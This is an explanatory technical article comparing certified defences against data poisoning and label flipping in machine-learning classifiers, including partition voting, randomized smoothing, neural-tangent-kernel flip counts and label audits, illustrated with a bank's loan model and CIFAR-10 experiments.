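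The method also has no corruption budget. One labelled picture can be enough to force the label of another, so a single false label can lead to a wrong prediction. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues produces a picture labelled "dog" whose features are close to those of the target fish. If that picture were among the labelled ones and the head fitted it with a sufficient margin, the method would certify the fish as a dog.

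### Adding a budget with nearby pictures

Several close neighbours could supply the missing budget. This is an inference from the bounds above, since Khosravani does not consider wrong labels. Let m be a margin fixed in advance, and assume that the true head satisfies the Lipschitz limit L and has a margin of at least m on every correctly labelled picture. A head counts as mistaken about a labelled picture unless it gives the recorded label with a margin of at least m.

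Suppose b + 1 pictures labelled "dog" are closer than m/L to the new picture. A head that gives the new picture another label has a margin of at most zero for "dog" there, so its margin for "dog" is below m at each of the b + 1 neighbours, and it makes b + 1 mistakes. If at most b of the labels are wrong, the true head makes at most b mistakes, so it must label the new picture "dog". With L = 2, m = 3 and b = 2, three pictures labelled "dog" closer than 1.5 are enough. The local-margin method of Blum and Saless leads to the same rule when distances are measured between features.

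If one labelled picture in each neighbourhood is enough without corruption, a budget of b = 5 would require six in each, or 11 if an attacker can flip labels after the bank has bought them. The CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 labels would then need about 300 or 550, assuming the same neighbourhoods still cover the same pictures.

The margin assumption is partly testable. If it holds, two correctly labelled pictures from different categories must be at least 2m/L apart, so one confirmed pair closer than that would disprove it. The encoder needs separate protection. A poisoned picture next to the target counts as one wrong label and uses one unit of the budget, but an attacker who corrupts the encoder's training data can move the target fish in among correctly labelled dogs, so that all b + 1 neighbours support the wrong label.

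## How certificates compare with other defences against data poisoning

A bank that uses a large neural network can rarely certify the network's predictions, because a class H wide enough to contain the network is usually too wide to determine a new applicant's label. Most provable defences against data poisoning avoid this difficulty by guaranteeing only that an attacker with a limited budget could not have changed the prediction. This guarantee, called a stability certificate, needs no assumption about the true rule, but it does not establish that the prediction is correct.

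### A stable prediction can be wrong

Gao and colleagues define a certifying learner as one that outputs a label and a number b for every test point. The label must stay the same whichever b training records an attacker changes, but it need not be correct. Balcan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this definition with a learner that ignores its training data and always answers −1. No attack on the data can change its answers, so any b it outputs is valid, however large. If −1 means that a loan applicant will default, this learner would be wrong about 90% of applicants at a bank where 90% repay.

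Gao and colleagues also measure how often a label is both stable and correct, and this learner would score only 10% on that measure. But the measure is an average over the population, so an applicant can't use it to tell whether her own label is right.

A stability certificate can let her rule out a small enough attack as the reason for her rejection. Suppose the bank shows that no set of up to 50 changes to its current records would alter her prediction. If an attacker flipped at most 50 labels, flipping them back is one such set, so the bank would have made the same prediction from the original records. The bank's model may still be wrong about her for another reason, such as a lack of similar borrowers.

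The two kinds of certificate can give very different numbers for the same data. In an earlier example, the best classifier that gave an applicant +1 made 38 mistakes on the bank's records, and the best one that gave her −1 made 61. Suppose the bank's learner picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes. After any 11 further label flips, the best +1 classifier makes at most 49 mistakes and the best −1 classifier at least 50, so the prediction is stable under 11 flips. The other certificate guarantees that +1 is correct if the true rule is in H and at most 60 of the labels already in the records are wrong.

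### Voting over separate parts

The most common way to obtain stability certificates is to train many models and let them vote. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published the standard version in 2021. Against label flips, a bank with 10,000 records could use it as follows:

1. It sorts the records without looking at their labels and divides them into 50 parts of 200. An attacker who flips a label therefore can't move a record to another part.
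2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. Each model predicts a label for the applicant, and the bank adopts the label with the most votes.

A flipped label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 34 models vote +1 and 16 vote −1. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 18 by two, so nine flips can at most produce a 25–25 tie. The prediction therefore withstands nine flips if the bank's rule resolves ties as +1, but only eight if it resolves them as −1.

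Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, state the general formula. If the winning label has n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, the prediction withstands

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

flips, where t is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if it loses them. With more than two labels, the closest rival is the one with the largest value of n₂ + t.

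The guarantee holds for any kind of model if training on the same part always gives the same result. It can also cover inserted and deleted records if the bank assigns each record to a part by its content. Replacing a record then counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data reduces accuracy. Even a unanimous vote among 50 models withstands at most 25 flips. To withstand 50, the bank must split its data into at least 100 parts, which leaves 100 records for each model. Models trained on so little data make more mistakes and disagree more often, and disagreement reduces the number of flips the vote is guaranteed to withstand.

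Voting also works for numerical predictions, which certificates for labels do not cover. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) replaces the majority with the median. Suppose five models, each trained on a separate part of the data, forecast that a loan will lose 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 thousand dollars. To push the median from 4 to above 5.4, an attacker has to raise two of the four lower forecasts above 5.4, so the bound withstands a change to one part. In the paper's experiments, the method could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was.

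### Counting the flips that each part withstands

The vote count assumes that a single change to any model's training data could switch its vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption and show that it is often too pessimistic. In the loan forecast, suppose an attacker needs 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes to raise the models that forecast 2, 3, 4 and 5 above 5.4. The smallest successful attack raises two of them with 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so the bound holds after any six.

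The same reasoning improves the guarantee for the 34–16 vote. If ties go to +1, the attacker has to switch ten votes. If switching any of the 34 models takes at least three flips, the attacker needs at least 30, so the prediction withstands 29 flips instead of nine. If the number of flips varies by model, the bank adds up the ten smallest numbers and subtracts one.

With three or more labels, the attacker has more options. If "dog" leads "cat", moving a vote from "dog" to "cat" reduces the lead by two. Moving it from "dog" to "fish" reduces the lead by only one but may need fewer flips. EnsembleCert, a method from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, finds the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips by solving a version of the knapsack problem. The challenger only has to overtake the original winner, because the prediction still changes if a third label ends up ahead of both. The computation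 time for each challenger grows with the square of the number of parts, so the method is practical even for large ensembles.

Finding how many label flips each model withstands is harder. LabelCert, which Sabanayagam and colleagues published in 2025, gives exact answers for very wide neural networks, but it is practical for only a few hundred labelled records. Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation much faster.

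Both methods use the mathematical result that training a network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to using a kernel method, which compares a new case with every training record through a similarity score. This score, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design and the facts in the two records, but not on their labels.

For one training objective, the equivalent kernel method is a support vector machine. It gives each training record a weight between 0 and a limit C, and these weights normally depend on all the labels, which makes the effect of a flip hard to calculate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if C is small enough, every record gets the weight C whatever the labels are. For two labels, the prediction for x is then the sign of

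y₁Q(x, x₁) + y₂Q(x, x₂) + … + yₙQ(x, xₙ),

where Q is the similarity score.

The prediction is in effect a weighted vote among the training labels, in which a record counts for more the more it resembles the applicant. Suppose five records contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2 to the predicted label, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. If the attacker flips the label that contributes 5, the total falls to 2. Flipping the one that contributes 4 as well brings it to −6, which changes the prediction. No single flip could do this, so the prediction withstands exactly one. In general, the attacker does best by flipping the largest contributions first, so a computer can find the exact number of flips a prediction withstands by sorting the contributions.

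The same calculation works for wide networks trained to minimise squared error. The training records get unequal weights, but these again do not depend on the labels. A setting λ controls how strongly training discourages the network from fitting individual labels closely.

### How much the flip counts help

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. With λ = 100 and ten parts, half of the correctly classified test pictures kept their label under any 219 flips. With 1,000 parts, half withstood only 173. Under the unit-cost assumption, no vote among ten models could withstand more than five flips. The difference between small and large ensembles was greater on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where half withstood 356 flips with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200.

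Dividing the data among fewer models gives each one more evidence, so the attacker has to flip more labels to switch its vote. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better still. On CIFAR-10, some of the support vector machine's correct predictions withstood up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set. Under the unit-cost assumption, a vote among 1,000 models can't guarantee a prediction against more than 500 flips.

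These results depend on the models being insensitive to individual labels. When λ was very small, using more parts improved the guarantee. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small C also trades accuracy for robustness, but report that accuracy remained competitive. The learner that always answers −1 is the extreme case of this trade-off, so a high number of flips means little unless the bank also reports how often the predictions are right.

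The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the support vector machine is very likely to be at most of order ln(w)/√w. Increasing w from 1,000 to a million reduces this bound only about 16-fold.

The CIFAR-10 networks were also simple, each with one hidden layer without an activation function, so they computed linear functions of their inputs. These inputs were features from a separate encoder trained on unlabelled pictures. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about deep networks trained from scratch, and the guarantee doesn't cover tampering with the encoder's training pictures. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried networks of ordinary width, with a looser method for bounding the effect of flips, and again found an improvement when the number of parts was small or moderate.

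### Averaging over random changes to the data

Randomized smoothing makes predictions stable by adding noise. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to flipped labels. Their method flips each training label with probability q, trains a linear classifier, and predicts the label that x would receive most often over all the random flips. Because many labels are already flipped at random, a few more flipped by an attacker make little difference.

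For linear classifiers, they could bound how often the less common label occurs without training thousands of models. If p is an upper bound on this share, the prediction withstands r flips for any r up to

ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.3 and p = 1%, this allows four flips. Raising q to 0.4 would allow 19 flips if p stayed the same, but more noise also destroys evidence, so p tends to rise.

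Another form of smoothing trains each model on a random sample of the records. Suppose the bank draws 100 of its 10,000 records for each model, and an attacker has altered ten. The chance that a sample contains an altered record is at most 100 × 10 / 10,000, or 10%. The attack can therefore change each label's share of the vote by at most ten percentage points, so a label that wins by 65% to 35% is safe. The bank can train only a limited number of models, so it has to estimate these shares, and the guarantee holds with a chosen statistical confidence.

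Later work extends smoothing to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters the test input as well as the training data, for example by adding a trigger phrase to a message. A vote over separate parts does not cover this, because every model sees the altered message. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the user set four limits on the attacker:

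- how many training records he alters
- how far he changes the facts in each one
- how far he changes its label
- how far he changes the test input

Rose and Oprea's method samples the training records, adds noise to their facts and labels, and adds noise to the test input. It then bounds how much any permitted attack could change the distribution of these noisy datasets. It uses this bound and the vote shares in a small optimisation problem to determine whether another label could overtake the winner. Earlier methods needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attack, whereas this one can combine separate bounds for each type of noise. It assumes that the attacker can alter records but not insert or delete them.

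Rose and Oprea also cite certificates for graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) analyse these networks through the neural tangent kernel, so they do not need to divide linked records into separate parts.

A certificate of correctness deals with triggers differently because its proof applies to the test point as it arrives. If a spammer adds a trigger phrase to a message and the bank's filter finds a certificate for the altered message, the certified label is correct for that message under the usual two premises, however much he changed it. But he may be able to alter the message until it has no certificate.

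### What error a learner can achieve

Stability is valuable when a learner is also accurate. Hanneke and colleagues separate the two in their analysis of targeted attacks. A prediction can be wrong under attack only if it was already wrong when the model was trained on clean data or if the attacker can change it. If a model trained on clean data is wrong about 1% of applicants and an attacker can change its prediction for 3%, then at most 4% of applicants can receive a wrong prediction under attack.

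Gao and colleagues prove that learners can make this total arbitrarily small, given enough data, if the class is learnable without an attack and the number of corrupted records grows more slowly than the training set. Their proof uses a vote over parts. The parts must greatly outnumber the corrupted records, but each must contain enough records to train an accurate model.

Suppose the bank splits its training records into ten parts for every corrupted record it wants to tolerate. With 10,000 records, 100 of them corrupt, it needs 1,000 parts of ten records each. If it collects a million records and the number of corrupt ones grows only to 1,000, each part has 100 records, and the models improve. If the corrupt share stays at 1%, each part still has ten records, and the extra data does not improve the models.

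If the attacker does not know the bank's random choices, the bank can keep the average error low with a simpler method. It trains one model on a random sample of √(m/b) records, where m is the number of records and b is the number that may be corrupt. With m = 10,000 and b = 4, the sample has 50 records and at most a 2% chance of containing a corrupt one. This method gives no stability certificate, because an applicant cannot know whether the sample was clean.

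When a fixed share η of the data is corrupt, the learner of Hanneke and colleagues achieves the optimal order of error in the realizable case, dη for VC dimension d. It can also provide a stability certificate against about that much corruption for all but a similar share of test points. It combines many classifiers into a rule that may lie outside H. For learners that must output a single half-space in d dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues prove an error bound of order d³η. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, and ignoring constants, this bound is 100%, compared with about 1% for the combined rule.

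If no classifier in H is perfect, even the best learners lose more accuracy. For every deterministic learner, Hanneke and colleagues construct a class of two classifiers and a population on which a targeted attack makes the learner's error at least twice that of the better classifier. Their deterministic learner has error at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη.

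These average guarantees can apply where no individual certificate exists. In the earlier example of borrowers spread around a circle, all of whom repay, the bank can't certify any new applicant on the circle. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so Hanneke and colleagues' learner would still be right about all but a share of order 3η of these applicants, even if an attacker targeted each one. It could also give most of them stability certificates, though it couldn't prove to any of them that her label is correct.

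### Filtering, auditing and adversarial training

Many defences offer no proof for an individual prediction. The most common of these, filters and label audits, delete suspicious records before training. Dey and Islam studied a label-flipping attack in which 1,500 false labels in CIFAR-10 made the trained network misclassify pictures containing a faint pattern. After each audit, they retrained the network on the remaining pictures and measured how often the attack still worked.

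| Defence | Pictures deleted | Trucks labelled as deer | Dogs labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Confident Learning | 2,981 / 2,728 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with category averages | 2,981 / 2,728 | 0.2% | 24.3% |

Where the table gives two numbers of deletions, the first is for trucks and the second is for dogs. A network trained on correct labels would make these mistakes 0.1% of the time for trucks and 6.1% for dogs.

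SPECTRE looks for unusual groups of pictures in the features of a network trained on the corrupted labels. The audit in the last row uses an encoder trained without the labels, and flags a picture if its features are closer to another category's average than to its own category's. Against the truck attack, the audit deleted far fewer pictures than SPECTRE, and the network retrained after the audit was more accurate on ordinary pictures (92.2%) than the one retrained after SPECTRE (90.9%).

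Audits can therefore remove attacks too large for the stability certificates above to cover. The 1,500 flips in this experiment exceed the 1,000 at which no single-model certificates for CIFAR-10 remained. But the same audit left about a quarter of the dog attack in place, and the defender would not have known this without testing pictures that contained the trigger.

The audit based on category averages was also the one that failed against an attacker who expected it, finding only 1.4% of the dog labels he flipped. A cruder audit, which checks whether a picture's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours, found 58.5% of the same flips. Under the same limit on suspicious scores, the attacker could get only five flips past the neighbour check, compared with 579 past the category-average audit.

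Finding more of the false labels did not always help. In one test against an adaptive attacker, one audit caught 45.0% of the false labels and another caught 28.4%, but the attack's success rates after retraining differed by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance. Dey and Islam conclude that a defender should judge an audit by the retrained model instead of by how many false labels it detects.

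In adversarial training, the model learns from deliberately altered examples so that it can resist similar alterations. Mohgaonkar and colleagues group it with filtering as a defence that often relies on rules of thumb, and cite work in which attackers overcame such defences by adapting to them. Without a proof, success against simulated attacks does not show how a new attack could affect the prediction for one applicant.

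General precautions against overfitting may not help either. Gao and colleagues tried randomly hiding some of the input during training and penalising large weights, but neither protected their models against targeted poisoning. Convolutional networks were more accurate than simpler models but also more vulnerable, possibly because they fit the training data more closely.

### The defences side by side

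| Defence | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Models | What the recipient can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate made of blocks | The label is correct | The true rule is in H, and at most b labels on the list are wrong | Any, since the proof ignores the model | The records and the proof | Many applicants have no certificate |
| Vote over parts, one change per part | The attack did not change the prediction | The attacker made a limited number of changes | Any with repeatable training | The votes, but only by retraining every model | One model per part, each with less data |
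| Vote over parts with flip counts | The attack did not change the prediction | The attacker flipped a limited number of labels | Exact or nearly exact for very wide networks, looser for others | The votes and flip counts, with all the data | Calculating the flip counts |
| Randomized smoothing | The attack did not change the prediction, often with a stated confidence | The number and size of the changes are limited | Linear classifiers in the 2020 label-flip method, any model in general | The vote shares, but only by repeating the procedure | Many training runs and some loss of accuracy |
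| Filtering and label auditing | Nothing about an individual prediction | False labels look unusual | Any | The deleted records | Loss of correct data |
| Adversarial training | Nothing about an individual prediction | Real attacks resemble those used in training | Depends on the method | Results on test cases | Extra training |

The recipient's ability to check the result differs most between blocks and votes. An applicant who receives six blocks can check the arithmetic herself and ask someone to confirm the labels. If the bank instead tells her that its models voted 34 to 16, she has to trust the count or retrain all 50 models on records she is probably not allowed to see. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm the count without revealing the records, but it would have to cover both the training and the predictions of every model.

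However, the bank can offer her a stability certificate for a complicated network. A certificate of correctness for such a network would need an implausible class H or a rule about distances, such as the Lipschitz limit in the previous section.

### Using them together

Voting over parts, like joining blocks or chunks, relies on the fact that b wrong labels can affect at most b of them. But a model trained on a clean part can still be wrong, whereas a clean block forces the correct label if the true rule is in H.

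The bank can therefore get both kinds of guarantee from the same division of its data. Suppose it uses linear classifiers and divides its records into 101 parts, each of which some linear classifier fits perfectly. In 60 parts, every perfectly fitting classifier gives the applicant +1, while in the other 41, some give +1 and others give −1. If the bank trains a perfectly fitting classifier on each part, the 60 parts will vote +1, and in the worst case the other 41 will vote −1. Under the unit-cost assumption, the majority vote stays +1 after any nine flips. The 60 parts also guarantee that +1 is correct if the true rule is linear and at most 59 labels are wrong, because at least one of those parts must then be clean.

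The reverse can also happen. For an applicant on the circle, for example, all 101 models might vote +1 even though no part forces that label. Her prediction would withstand 50 flips, but these parts would not prove it correct.

A conflict between the two guarantees can help the bank find the source of an error. Suppose its network predicts +1 for an applicant and would still do so after any 50 label flips, while the records contain a certificate for −1 with b = 50. If at most 50 labels are wrong, poisoning cannot explain the disagreement, because the network would have predicted +1 from clean data too. Either the network would misclassify her even without an attack, or the true rule lies outside H. Collecting more data on similar applicants or reconsidering H would be more useful than searching for tampered records.

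Filtering combines easily with certificates of correctness, because the bank can search for a certificate in the records that remain after filtering. But the bank should not lower b just because it ran a filter.

To keep the guarantee for a vote over parts, the bank has to run the filter separately within each part or use a filter that ignores the labels. If a filter compares labels across the whole dataset, one flipped label can change which records it deletes from several parts, and so affect several votes.
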